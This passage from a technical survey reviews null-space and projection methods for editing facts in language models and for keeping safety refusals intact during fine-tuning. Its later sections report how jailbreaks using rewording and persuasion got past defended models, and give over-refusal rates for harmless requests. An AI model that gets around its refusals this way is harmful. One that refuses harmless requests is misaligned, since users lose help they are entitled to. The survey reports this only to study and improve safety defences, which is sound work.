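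The comparison of PiSSA with MiLoRA gives more direct evidence, because the two methods differ in where the adapter starts. After training on mathematics, PiSSA scored 7 points lower than MiLoRA on the easy science questions, 5 points lower on the hard ones and 1 point lower on social reasoning. PiSSA also learned more mathematics, so some of the extra forgetting may reflect larger changes to the model. In the commonsense experiment PiSSA did far worse, but it failed to learn even the tasks it was training on, so its low scores on other skills are weak evidence about which directions store old knowledge.

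## Editing facts inside a null space: AlphaEdit and what its projection contributes

The singular values of a weight matrix are an unreliable guide to the inputs a layer usually receives. Knowledge editing measures those inputs instead, on a large scale. It changes individual facts in a language model by calculating new values for a few weight matrices, without training the model on new text. AlphaEdit, an influential editing method, confines each change to the approximate null space of activations from 100,000 facts. It edits a few thousand facts very well, but it is much less clear that the null space is the reason.

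### A layer as a store of facts

Each block of a language model contains a feed-forward network with two weight matrices. The first, followed by a non-linear function, produces a long activation. The second, W, turns this activation into an output that the model adds to its running representation of the text. Editing methods treat W as a memory. Its input, the key, encodes a subject and a relation, as in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and its output, the value, encodes the object, "basketball". To make the model answer "baseball", these methods find the key k and a value v that produces that answer, then change W so that Wk = v.

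In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) read the key at the last token of the subject's name and average it over several random opening phrases. To find the value, they freeze the weights and run gradient descent on the activation until the model gives the new answer. Once the key and value are known, computing the weight change is a linear algebra problem.

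This picture describes how the methods write a fact, but the model may store the fact elsewhere. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) make this point in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, where they used AlphaEdit to change facts in Llama 3.1 8B through English prompts. The edited model preferred the new answer in 97% of cases in English, but in only 59% in Hindi and 58% in Chinese. The same fact has a different key in each language, and the edit attaches the new value only to the English key.

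### MEMIT: protecting old facts with a penalty

MEMIT, the method of Meng and colleagues, is the usual baseline for AlphaEdit. Put the keys of the new facts side by side as the columns of a matrix K₁ and their target values in V₁. Do the same for the facts to preserve, with K₀ and V₀. The current weights already give WK₀ = V₀, so a change Δ disturbs the old values by ΔK₀. MEMIT solves

minimise ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖²,

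where the first term is the error on the new facts and the second is the damage to the old ones. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁.

R is the gap between the target values and the layer's current outputs. The old facts enter only through K₀K₀ᵀ, the key covariance, which measures how strongly old keys use each direction. Nobody has a list of all the facts a model stores, so Meng and colleagues estimate the covariance from a sample of inputs. They multiply the estimate by a weight, typically 15,000, that sets the importance of old facts relative to new ones.

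The inverse in MEMIT's formula acts like a soft projection, shrinking the change most along the directions that old keys use most, much as orthogonal weight modification does. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that MEMIT's predecessor, ROME, has the same aim but forces the new fact to fit exactly. MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (six in GPT-J) and recomputes the keys after changing each layer.

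MEMIT wrote 10,000 facts in a single batch into GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. The model's accuracy on those facts rose from 26.4% to 96.7%, while its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. Editing in sequence is harder. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when MEMIT was used to make 2,000 edits to GPT-J one at a time, the score on neighbouring facts declined continuously.

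### AlphaEdit: replacing the penalty with a projection

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, argue that MEMIT's objective forces a compromise between new facts and old ones, and that the errors accumulate over many edits. Their method removes the old facts from the objective and protects them with a projection:

1. Collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and compute K₀K₀ᵀ.
2. Decompose this matrix into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures the squared size of the old keys along it.
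3. Treat every direction whose eigenvalue is below a threshold as free, and build the matrix P that projects onto the free directions.
4. Replace Δ with ΔP, so that the edit can respond only to the free part of a key.

The paper gives the threshold as 0.01, but the released code uses 0.02, according to Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*. If the old keys had no component at all in the free directions, ΔPK₀ would be zero, and the layer-by-layer guarantee of gradient projection memory would apply. The objective then needs no term for old facts:

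minimise ‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + λ‖ΔP‖².

The second term protects the keys of earlier edits, Kₚ, and the third keeps the change small. The solution is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + λI)⁻¹.

P doesn't depend on the new facts, so it needs computing only once. AlphaEdit's formula differs from MEMIT's in two ways, although Fang and colleagues describe the method as one extra line of code in MEMIT. It adds P, and it replaces K₀K₀ᵀ in the inverse with λI, which penalises change equally in all free directions.

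In the two-weight example, the old key is (1, 0) and the new key (0.6, 0.8) should give 3. With λ close to zero, AlphaEdit moves the weights from (2, 0) to (2, 2.25) in a single calculation, the same answer that repeated projected steps approach. MEMIT also gives (2, 2.25), because these weights satisfy both facts and minimizing its penalty leads to them. If there were a second old key, (0, 0.1), whose output should stay at 0, its eigenvalue would be 0.01. With a threshold of 0.02, AlphaEdit would still treat the second direction as free, and the output for that key would become 0.225.

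The main experiments used CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts, and made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. An edit counts as successful if the model finds the new answer more probable than the old one, so guessing would score about 50%. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, and its last column covers related subjects whose facts should not change. RECT, another method, limits the size of updates.

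| | Edit success | Success on rephrased prompts | Neighbouring facts intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| RECT | 66.1% | 63.6% | 61.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit also kept the model's scores on six general language tests at their original level through 3,000 edits, while the other methods' scores approached zero after 2,000. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the projection. As evidence, they report that adding their projection code to MEMIT, RECT and a third method raised editing scores by an average of 28% and general ability by 43%.

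AlphaEdit's advantage depends on the model. On GPT-J, MEMIT's edit success was already 98.6%, against 99.8% for AlphaEdit, and the gain was mostly in neighbouring facts, where AlphaEdit left 75.5% intact and MEMIT 63.6%. Preservation was still far from complete. On Llama 3, the score for neighbouring facts fell by more than 20 points from 89.5% after editing with AlphaEdit. It would not have fallen if the method's guarantee covered those facts.

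### Measured leakage

Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that the key covariance is typically full-rank, so every direction has a positive eigenvalue and the true null space contains only the zero vector. This is expected, since the covariance is computed from 100,000 varied keys, and keys in Llama 3 8B have only about 14,000 dimensions. AlphaEdit therefore has room to edit only because its threshold counts directions with small positive eigenvalues as part of the null space.

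They measured leakage as the size of ΔK₀, the total disturbance to the old values, which would be zero if the guarantee held. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's leakage grew steadily and often exceeded MEMIT's.

The formulas suggest why AlphaEdit leaks more than MEMIT despite its projection. The table shows how heavily each method penalises a change along a direction, depending on how much the old keys use that direction. The figures follow from settings in Liu and colleagues' experiments: a weight of 15,000 for MEMIT and λ = 10 for AlphaEdit.

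| Squared size of old keys along the direction | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | AlphaEdit with an old-key penalty of weight 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | blocked | blocked |
| 0.015 | 225 | 10 | 55 |
| 0.001 | 15 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.0001 | 1.5 | 10 | 10.3 |

Above the threshold, AlphaEdit is stricter than any penalty. Just below it, AlphaEdit restrains the change about 30 times less than MEMIT, and it treats directions that old keys use a little the same as those they hardly use. If many directions lie in that range, the leakage through them could easily outweigh what the projection blocks.

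### BetaEdit's repair

Liu and colleagues put the penalty on old keys back into the objective, inside the projected space, as in the last column of the table. They also recompute the projection every 1,000 edits so that it covers the keys of earlier edits as well as the original sample.

The test consisted of 10,000 edits made one at a time, which is harsher than editing in batches. The measure of success is also stricter, since the new answer has to be the model's top choice. All three methods in the table penalise changes to earlier edits. zsRE is a set of question-and-answer facts.

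| Model | Facts | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | CounterFact | 0% | 0% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | zsRE | 90.0% | 0% | 92.1% |
| GPT-J 6B | CounterFact | 27.2% | 82.6% | 86.0% |
| GPT-J 6B | zsRE | 0% | 88.3% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | CounterFact | 0% | 0% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | zsRE | 93.2% | 0% | 96.6% |

BetaEdit is the only method that works in all six cases. AlphaEdit does much better than MEMIT on GPT-J but fails completely on the two newer models, even on zsRE, where MEMIT still scores at least 90%. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit had dropped to zero on both newer models by 5,000 edits, while MEMIT was still above 85%.

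BetaEdit itself preserves knowledge unevenly. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, Llama scored 57.4% on the general-knowledge exam MMLU, slightly below its 60.1% after 300 edits. But the share of neighbouring facts it answered correctly had fallen to 10.2%, from 21.8% before editing. A general exam evidently doesn't detect much of the damage close to the edited facts.

AlphaEdit's success depends heavily on the term it already includes to protect earlier edits. In a separate comparison at 2,000 CounterFact edits, success was between 95.6% and 98.0% on the three models with this term and zero on all three without it. Besides helping the models retain earlier edits, the term preserved their general ability. Liu and colleagues argue that without it, edits with overlapping keys keep pushing the weights in the same directions until the accumulated change overwhelms the layer. They prove that the term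 makes the total change smaller, provided the edits don't oppose one another. Replacing the earlier keys with random ones also reduced the total change somewhat, but edit success fell considerably.

### Switching the projection off

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, tested the projection by removing it. They first examined P in Llama 3 8B and found it close to the identity matrix, which leaves an update unchanged. Only a few dozen directions, well under 1% of the total, had eigenvalues above the threshold. The projectors for Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo 3 7B were similar.

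This alone doesn't prove that the projection is useless. A few dozen directions can account for a large part of the keys' squared size, as the first few often do in other layers, and blocking them could then prevent most of the damage. Comparing AlphaEdit with and without P at the same regularisation strength λ gives stronger evidence. After about 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, the two versions scored almost the same on edit success, rephrased prompts and neighbouring facts across most of the range of λ.

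Changing λ had a much larger effect. At 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and all three scores collapsed. At 0.0001, the updates had large temporary spikes, and from 0.001 upwards they stayed bounded. Yang and colleagues therefore call regularisation the main control knob, but their other results suggest that the exact value of λ matters little once it is large enough to keep the updates stable. Between 0.001 and 1, the average of the three scores varied by only 0.8 points on Llama, 1.6 on Qwen and 0.4 on Olmo.

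Two of their other experiments suggest that the projection does help. One version of their own method penalises all weights equally and has no projection, which should make it equivalent to AlphaEdit without P. With λ = 0.001 on Llama, it kept 72.2% of neighbouring facts intact, against 75.0% for AlphaEdit with P at the same strength. Edit success was 99.9% for both. If the two runs were otherwise alike, the projection increased the share of neighbouring facts kept intact by almost three percentage points, a small gain but larger than the variation Yang and colleagues saw between random seeds.

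They also tried lowering the threshold so that P removes more directions. This preserved more neighbouring facts, but edit success and success on rephrased prompts fell sharply, because the removed directions also contain part of the new keys. AlphaEdit's formula uses the new keys only in their projected form, PK₁, so if P removes most of a new key, the layer has little left to identify the fact with.

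Their replacement, FisherEdit, drops the projection and penalises changes to each weight according to its estimated importance, much like elastic weight consolidation. It scored slightly higher than AlphaEdit on all three models, by 0.3 to 1.9 points on average when AlphaEdit used its best tested λ. Its preparation took 18 minutes, compared with almost 11 hours for AlphaEdit. A projection therefore isn't necessary for good results at this scale. But the experiment made only 1,000 edits, in batches, whereas Liu and colleagues saw AlphaEdit fail at 5,000 single edits, so these results can't show what the projection does in long sequences.

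### A stress test at 10,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original experiments with the released code and extended them. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, 99.3% of edits succeeded, 93.4% held on rephrased prompts, and 69.0% of neighbouring facts were intact, all within about a point of the original figures. Results for GPT-J and GPT-2 XL also matched.

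The longer runs were less orderly. The table shows edit success on CounterFact, by the original measure, for which 50% is about chance.

| | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the drop at 5,000 edits may come from a null space that has filled up. That explanation is hard to reconcile with GPT-J's recovery, since further edits would have to restore thousands of lost facts, though Suresh and Hariharan acknowledge that the recovery could be an artefact of the evaluation. Other experiments also cast doubt on the figures at 5,000. Sugawara and Okada measured 97.1% success after using AlphaEdit to make 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL in a single round, which is a gentler test than editing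 in sequence. Liu and colleagues measured 95.9% for GPT-J after 5,000 single edits, on their stricter test. A fault in the 5,000-edit runs or their evaluation seems at least as likely as a limit common to all four models.

The damage to general ability in Llama 3 8B is more believable, because it built up gradually across many measurements and agrees with Liu and colleagues' results. By 10,000 edits, the model's MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, had fallen from over 0.8 to below 0.1. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL were steadier, though they started with lower scores on several tests.

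Even at 2,000 edits, the edited models produced incoherent text while their edit scores remained excellent. A bug in the released code for generating text explains part of this, but fixing it helped the unedited models and the edited ones still wrote poorly. Edit success compares the probabilities of two answers, so a model can score well even if it can't write coherent text.

The method also failed on two of the five newer models that Suresh and Hariharan tried, with edit success of 49% on Phi-3 and 45% on Gemma 2. The Phi-3 test was probably faulty, because the model scored 46% before any editing, when it should have preferred the true answers and scored much lower. Gemma 2 may have failed because it normalises the output of the feed-forward network before adding it to the running representation, so later layers may not receive the value that AlphaEdit writes.

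### How much of the null-space explanation survives

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because how much AlphaEdit protects depends on its threshold. Gradient projection memory and Adam-NSCL set their thresholds relative to the activations they measure. AlphaEdit uses an absolute threshold of 0.02, which protects more directions in a model with large activations than in one with small activations.

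That may be why the projection looks negligible in some models and substantial in others. In GPT-2 XL, Sugawara and Okada found that 26.6% of the size of MEMIT's update lay outside AlphaEdit's null space, so the projection removes a real part of the update in that model. They also applied the projection to finished MEMIT updates when merging edits from ten separate users. The share of neighbouring facts left intact rose from 64.3% to 71.9%, while edit success fell from 90.8% to 82.5%. Yang and colleagues got the same trade-off by lowering the threshold on Llama. The standard threshold may also remove a useful number of directions in GPT-J, where AlphaEdit lasted much longer than MEMIT, but none of these experiments counted the directions removed there.

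Even where the projection has a real effect, it doesn't explain AlphaEdit's results in the way Fang and colleagues propose. After the 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit and MEMIT had left the same share of neighbouring facts intact, 64.4%, although AlphaEdit's update lay almost entirely inside the null space. AlphaEdit was better at writing the new facts, with 97.1% success against MEMIT's 90.8%. Its looser penalty in the free directions would explain that advantage at least as well as better protection of old knowledge would.

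The algebra itself is sound, and projection does best where the keys to protect are known exactly. An editor has only a sample of the keys that matter for a model's original knowledge, but it has a complete record of the keys it has edited. When Liu and colleagues added their regularly updated projection to MEMIT and two related methods, all three remained usable after 10,000 edits. In BetaEdit itself, leaving out the updates reduced success on Llama to zero by 5,000 edits, even with the old-key penalty in place. (Their formula also multiplies the original covariance by the penalty weight before applying the threshold, so the updated projection may protect many more of the original directions too. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.)

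This protection depends on different facts having different keys. Liu and colleagues normally read the key at the subject's name, which differs from one CounterFact edit to the next. When they read it at the last word of the prompt instead, often a word like "is", the keys overlapped heavily. Edit success on Llama fell to 54.7% after 300 edits and to zero after 2,000, even with the term that protects earlier edits. Editing the same subject several times causes a similar conflict, because the layer must produce different values for nearly the same key.

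## Protecting safety behaviour or general skills during fine-tuning

The projection that protects individual facts in knowledge editing can also protect whole kinds of behaviour. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning easily weakens this training. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on programming, German summaries and science questions, one after another, in all six possible orders. None of this material was meant to be harmful, but the share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 5.8% to an average of 33.5%.

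Some researchers use projection to protect safety behaviour while a model learns a new task. Others use it to protect general skills during safety training, which can make a model worse at reasoning or following instructions. The algebra is the same, and only the data that define the protected subspace differ. These data can only be a sample of all harmful or ordinary requests, so both uses depend on how representative the sample is.

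### Safe LoRA and SaLoRA

Hsu, Lin and Yu (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, take the safety subspace from the model's weights. Many open models come in two versions, one from before and one from after the training that teaches them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For each weight matrix, V is the later version minus the earlier one. Once ordinary LoRA fine-tuning has produced an update ΔW, Safe LoRA computes

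PΔW, where P = VVᵀ / ‖V‖,

and replaces ΔW with PΔW if the two point in sufficiently different directions.

This is nearly the reverse of the methods described so far. P gives the most weight to the output directions that the earlier training changed most and suppresses the others, so it moves an update into the "safe" directions instead of out of them. It doesn't keep the response to any particular input fixed. It also isn't strictly a projection, because doubling V would double P. And V contains everything the model learned between the two versions, not just how to refuse harmful requests.

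*SaLoRA* (2025) computes the safety subspace from the model's activations on harmful prompts paired with safe answers. It uses 70% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a standard collection. A fixed module then keeps the adapter's output orthogonal to the features these texts produce. Like O-LoRA's penalty, this constrains the output side, so the adapter can still change the layer's response to a harmful prompt.

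### How GuardSpace works

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, moved the constraint to the input side. Their method, GuardSpace, prepares each layer before fine-tuning begins:

1. Run 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench through the model, record the layer's inputs as the columns of X, and compute their covariance C = XXᵀ.
2. Multiply the layer's weights by the covariance and apply singular value decomposition to the result, WC.
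3. Multiply by C⁻¹, which turns the decomposition back into a list of components that add up to W. Freeze all but the 128 weakest, and use those as the starting values of an adapter BA.
4. Using another 520 harmful prompts, build a matrix P that removes every direction those prompts use, and place it in front of the adapter.

The layer then computes

W′x + BAPx,

where W′ is W minus the starting value of BAP, so the model behaves exactly as before when training begins. Only A and B change after that.

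Using the covariance C fixes a weakness of OPLoRA, which uses only the weights. In the earlier example, W had rows (10, 0) and (0, 0.1), and OPLoRA left the typical input (0.1, 5) almost unprotected. If that input is the only sample, WC is the outer product of the layer's response, (1, 0.5), and the input. Its one strong component therefore has (0.1, 5) as its input direction, and the adapter starts from a part of W that contributes nothing to the response.

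The projector keeps the adapter harmless during training. A harmless starting point isn't enough, because training can change the adapter in any direction. If x lies in the span of the sampled inputs, then Px = 0, and the layer's response is W′x whatever values A and B take. As in InfLoRA, the projection is part of the layer, so Adam's updates can't undo it. If every layer that training changes has such a projector, the layer-by-layer guarantee of gradient projection memory applies.

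The guarantee has a gap in practice. Zhang and colleagues define P by the directions whose eigenvalue is exactly zero, and they give no threshold for treating small eigenvalues as zero. But 520 prompts of 15 tokens each would supply 7,800 activations, almost twice the 4,096 dimensions of most layer inputs in Llama 2 7B. Probably no direction would then have an eigenvalue of exactly zero, as Liu and colleagues found for AlphaEdit, and the adapter could not learn. Since it does learn, rounding or an unstated cutoff must determine which directions it can use.

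The other gap is that the activations are sampled only from prompts, so the guarantee strictly covers only the model's choice of its first word. Once the model starts to answer, it also processes its own words, whose activations may have components outside the protected subspace. This may matter less than it seems, since safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. SaLoRA avoids the gap by including safe answers in its sample.

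### What GuardSpace achieved

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 examples of one task at a time: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news by topic, or solving grade-school maths problems (GSM8K). To simulate misuse, they replaced 10% of the examples with harmful ones. They gave the model harmful prompts it had not seen and used an automatic classifier to count the unsafe answers. The table also includes the defences SafeInstr, which adds examples of safe behaviour to the training data, and AsFT, which penalises updates that depart from the V of Safe LoRA.

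| | Unsafe answers, average of three tasks | Task accuracy, average | Unsafe answers after maths | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.4% | 35.8% | 2.4% | 13.8% |
| LoRA | 40.5% | 67.5% | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 17.6% | 64.7% | 36.0% | 23.6% |
| SafeInstr | 14.5% | 65.7% | 17.6% | 19.3% |
| AsFT | 8.1% | 67.9% | 14.4% | 26.0% |
| GuardSpace | 2.4% | 69.8% | 3.6% | 28.0% |

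(They also tried to reproduce SaLoRA but left it out because it did worse than all the other defences in their set-up.)

On average, GuardSpace kept the share of unsafe answers at its original level. When harmful examples made up between 0% and 20% of the maths data, GuardSpace gave 1.2% to 3.6% unsafe answers, while LoRA gave 8.8% to 60%. GuardSpace's advantage was much smaller when the data contained no harmful examples, and AsFT then did slightly better, with 2.4% unsafe answers against GuardSpace's 2.8%.

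Almost all of the protection comes from the projector. After maths training, 5.2% of answers were unsafe when the projector was used with an ordinary adapter that starts at zero. Using the special starting point without the projector resulted in 52.0% unsafe answers, hardly better than LoRA.

The comparison with replay is weak because the replay method, SafeInstr, had very little safety data. Zhang and colleagues describe giving it safety examples equal to 10% of the harmful ones, which would be about 10 examples in a training set of 1,000, while GuardSpace learned its directions from 1,040 harmful prompts. Even so, on Gemma 2 9B both methods gave 2.8% unsafe answers after maths training, and SafeInstr had the better maths score (76.2% against 70.2%). Both scores were below the 77.2% the model achieved before any fine-tuning, so not fine-tuning would have been the best choice in this case.

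The LoRA baselines were all trained at the same learning rate for 10 passes over the data, so the results don't show how much safety a lower learning rate or fewer passes would have preserved. GuardSpace's higher accuracy may be partly due to its adapter's higher rank, which is 128, compared with 8 for the LoRA baselines.

### Prompts unlike the sample

A projector built from one set of harmful prompts is useful only if it also covers others. Zhang and colleagues built versions of P from AdvBench, from two other collections and from a mixture, and all of them beat AsFT on the same test prompts. (They call one of the collections RealToxicityPrompts, but they cite and link to SORRY-Bench, a different set.) The number of prompts mattered more than their source. With 120 prompts, 24.8% of answers were unsafe, but the figure levelled off at 4% to 6% with more than 220. So a few hundred prompts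 seem to cover most of the directions associated with direct harmful requests.

Their tests did not include jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, show why this omission matters. They find the main directions of each layer's inputs on harmful prompts paired with refusals, and rewrite the layer's weights in those coordinates. They freeze the 10% of the new coefficients to which the safety loss is most sensitive, and train the rest. After they trained Llama 2 7B Chat on maths this way, no direct harmful request succeeded, but 9.6% of requests that another model had reworded over several attempts succeeded, as did 18.0% of those that used persuasion.

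Several other defences in the comparison also stopped every direct request but let through 30% or more of the persuasive ones. The comparison did not include GuardSpace, so its resistance to such prompts is unknown. A jailbreak may well produce activations that plain requests do not, in which case P would not stop the adapter from responding to them.

Changing the coordinates helped only a little more than freezing weights in their usual form. Averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak, 20.8% of attempts succeeded after ordinary fine-tuning, 9.2% when Kim and colleagues froze the most sensitive weights in their usual form, and 6.9% when they used the new coordinates. Maths accuracy was 41.2%, 40.4% and 39.0% respectively. The gain may have been small partly because safety overlaps heavily with general skills rather than occupying a distinct subspace.

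### Several rounds of fine-tuning

GuardSpace's experiments each involve a single round of fine-tuning, but a company may adapt the same model repeatedly. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, designed a method for that case. It works on the gradients of the adapter's own weights:

1. Compute these gradients on 500 examples of refusals and helpful answers, and find their main directions. About eight per layer account for 90% of the gradients' squared size.
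2. During fine-tuning, remove most or all of the task gradient's component along those directions, depending on how sensitive the layer is.
3. Add a penalty, which the projection doesn't touch, for changing the model's output probabilities on the safety examples.
4. After each round, test the model on 200 harmful prompts. If refusals have dropped by more than 5%, train for 200 more steps with safety examples mixed in.
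5. Recompute the directions and merge them with the old ones.

The protection is local, as in orthogonal gradient descent, and the optimizer rescales the gradient after the projection, so some leakage is inevitable. The penalty and the repairs in steps 3 and 4 are meant to limit it.

They adapted Llama 2 7B Chat to medicine, law, programming, finance and science in turn. Their safety score is the average of the model's scores for refusing harmful requests, answering truthfully and avoiding social bias. The table shows how this score changed over the five rounds. SafeGrad is an earlier method that removes the part of the task gradient that conflicts with safety. The data-mixing baseline adds 10% safety data to every round.

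| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| Mixing in safety data | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor's safety score falls by about two points a round, and the decline has not levelled off. Its average score on the new tasks after three rounds was 61.4, close to LoRA's 62.7. Most of the protection came from the projection, since a strict version without the penalty or the repairs scored 79.6 for safety. Updating the directions added five points, since safety ended at 80.1 when the method used only the original directions.

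Some of these results are hard to explain. Letting part of the task gradient through along the protected directions should weaken the protection, but it raised the safety score from 79.6 to 82.4. Guo and colleagues also give the repair threshold as 86.8 and report that every repair brought the model back above it, so the average after the third round should be at least 86.8, but they report 85.2. They may have confused the overall safety score with the refusal rate that the repairs depend on.

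Projection may not be necessary. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also ran three rounds, each with 5,000 task examples, and compared two kinds of replay using 500 safety examples. One trains the model on the refusals and helpful answers in those examples. The other, distillation, trains it to reproduce the original model's output scores on them. The table gives averages over three task orders. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refuses.

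| | Mistral 7B: harmful requests answered | Mistral 7B: over-refusal | Llama 3 8B: harmful requests answered | Llama 3 8B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Safe LoRA | 72.4% | – | 20.3% | 43.7% |
| Replay of safe answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |

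Distillation kept both models close to where they started through all three rounds without any projection, and task scores were about the same as with ordinary training. SafeAnchor contains a very similar penalty, but Guo and colleagues only tested it on top of the projection, where it added 1.3 points. On this evidence, the penalty alone might have provided most of the protection.

Replaying safe answers also worked far better here than mixing in safety data did in the SafeAnchor experiments, although the proportion of safety data was about the same. The two groups took their examples from different collections and measured safety differently, and either difference could explain the gap. Still, the gap suggests that a weak result for one form of replay is little evidence about replay in general.

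Preserving a model's safety behaviour also preserves its faults. Before fine-tuning, Mistral answered half of all harmful requests, and Llama refused nearly three-quarters of the harmless requests that looked suspicious. A perfect projection would have preserved both rates. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado describe Safe LoRA's effect on Llama as a trade-off, since it reduced harmful answers but increased over-refusal. But both figures moved a little more than halfway back to their original values, so Safe LoRA may have undone about half of the change in the model's behaviour. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not measure whether it also undid the task learning. On Mistral, Safe LoRA helped only when they applied it to every matrix, which reduced harmful answers from 77.5% to 50.4% in one task order.

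### Null-space constrained policy optimisation

Projection can also protect a model's general skills while it is trained to be safer. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a safety classifier scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Such training usually penalises changes to the original model's output probabilities. Niu and colleagues argue that this penalty pulls the model back toward unsafe answers, and they replace it with a projection.

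The method finds the protected subspace by running 1,000 examples of general instructions, maths and programming through the original model and computing the covariance of each layer's input activations. It protects directions with an eigenvalue above 0.0005 by removing them from every gradient during safety training. It computes the projector only once, which is reasonable for an input-side constraint.

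The proof that the responses stay the same assumes plain gradient descent and an exact null space, so it doesn't cover training with Adam. The threshold is also absolute, as in AlphaEdit.

They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 11,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and compared the results with eight other ways of training for safety. The table shows Qwen's scores with two of the strongest, W-DOOR and BFPO. W-DOOR is the safest of the eight, and BFPO, which mixes general data into the safety training, is among the best at preserving skills.

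| | Harmful requests answered (HarmBench) | Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | Grade-school maths | Harder maths (MATH) | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 13.8% | 41.9% | 81.7% | 74.8% | 24.1% |
| W-DOOR | 0.5% | 15.0% | 57.9% | 37.2% | 22.2% |
| BFPO | 11.3% | 34.3% | 83.9% | 74.6% | 24.4% |
| Null-space constrained | 0.5% | 19.5% | 82.0% | 75.1% | 24.1% |

The projected model is about as safe as W-DOOR and about as capable as BFPO. The results for Llama are similar. Its harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 7.5% to 0.2%, and its coding score stayed at 13.4%. Its largest loss was about three points, on an instruction-following test.

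These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the projection, because the methods also differ in their training data and in how they reward safe answers. A separate experiment isolates it by changing only the constraint. With neither the penalty nor the projection, the model became safe but lost much of its general ability. The usual penalty preserved its skills but left it much less safe, while the projection made it safe and preserved its skills. The projection also added less time to training than the penalty, which requires running a second copy of the model. A training step on Qwen took 94 seconds with neither constraint, 102 with the projection and 129 with the penalty.

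This is good evidence that the projection beats the penalty at its usual strength. A weaker penalty might do better, and the experiment didn't test using a smaller learning rate or mixing general data into the same training. Niu and colleagues report that the projected model's weights moved further than those of the other two versions, which would rule out smaller changes as the explanation. But they judged this from a two-dimensional t-SNE map, which doesn't reliably preserve distances.

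The protection extended to some skills that the sample didn't cover. The maths examples were grade-school level, but Qwen's score on olympiad problems barely changed (37.8% before training, 39.0% after), whereas W-DOOR reduced it to 15.2%. Using more examples preserved general skills better but made the model less safe, presumably because protecting more directions leaves less room for safety training. None of the 14 benchmarks measures over-refusal, so the safety gains may come partly from the model refusing more requests overall, including harmless ones.

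### Orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) protects general skills with gradients instead of activations. Its method, OGPSA, uses two sets of 200 examples, one of helpful answers and one for truthfulness. It computes the gradient of the average loss on each set, makes the two gradients perpendicular, and removes the components along both from the safety gradient. This resembles A-GEM with two reference gradients, except that OGPSA removes a component even when it would help general skills.

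The protected subspace therefore has two dimensions, in a model with seven billion weights. To first order, a projected step leaves the average loss on each set unchanged, but individual answers can change a great deal. The null-space method, by contrast, is designed to keep each layer's response to every sampled input unchanged.

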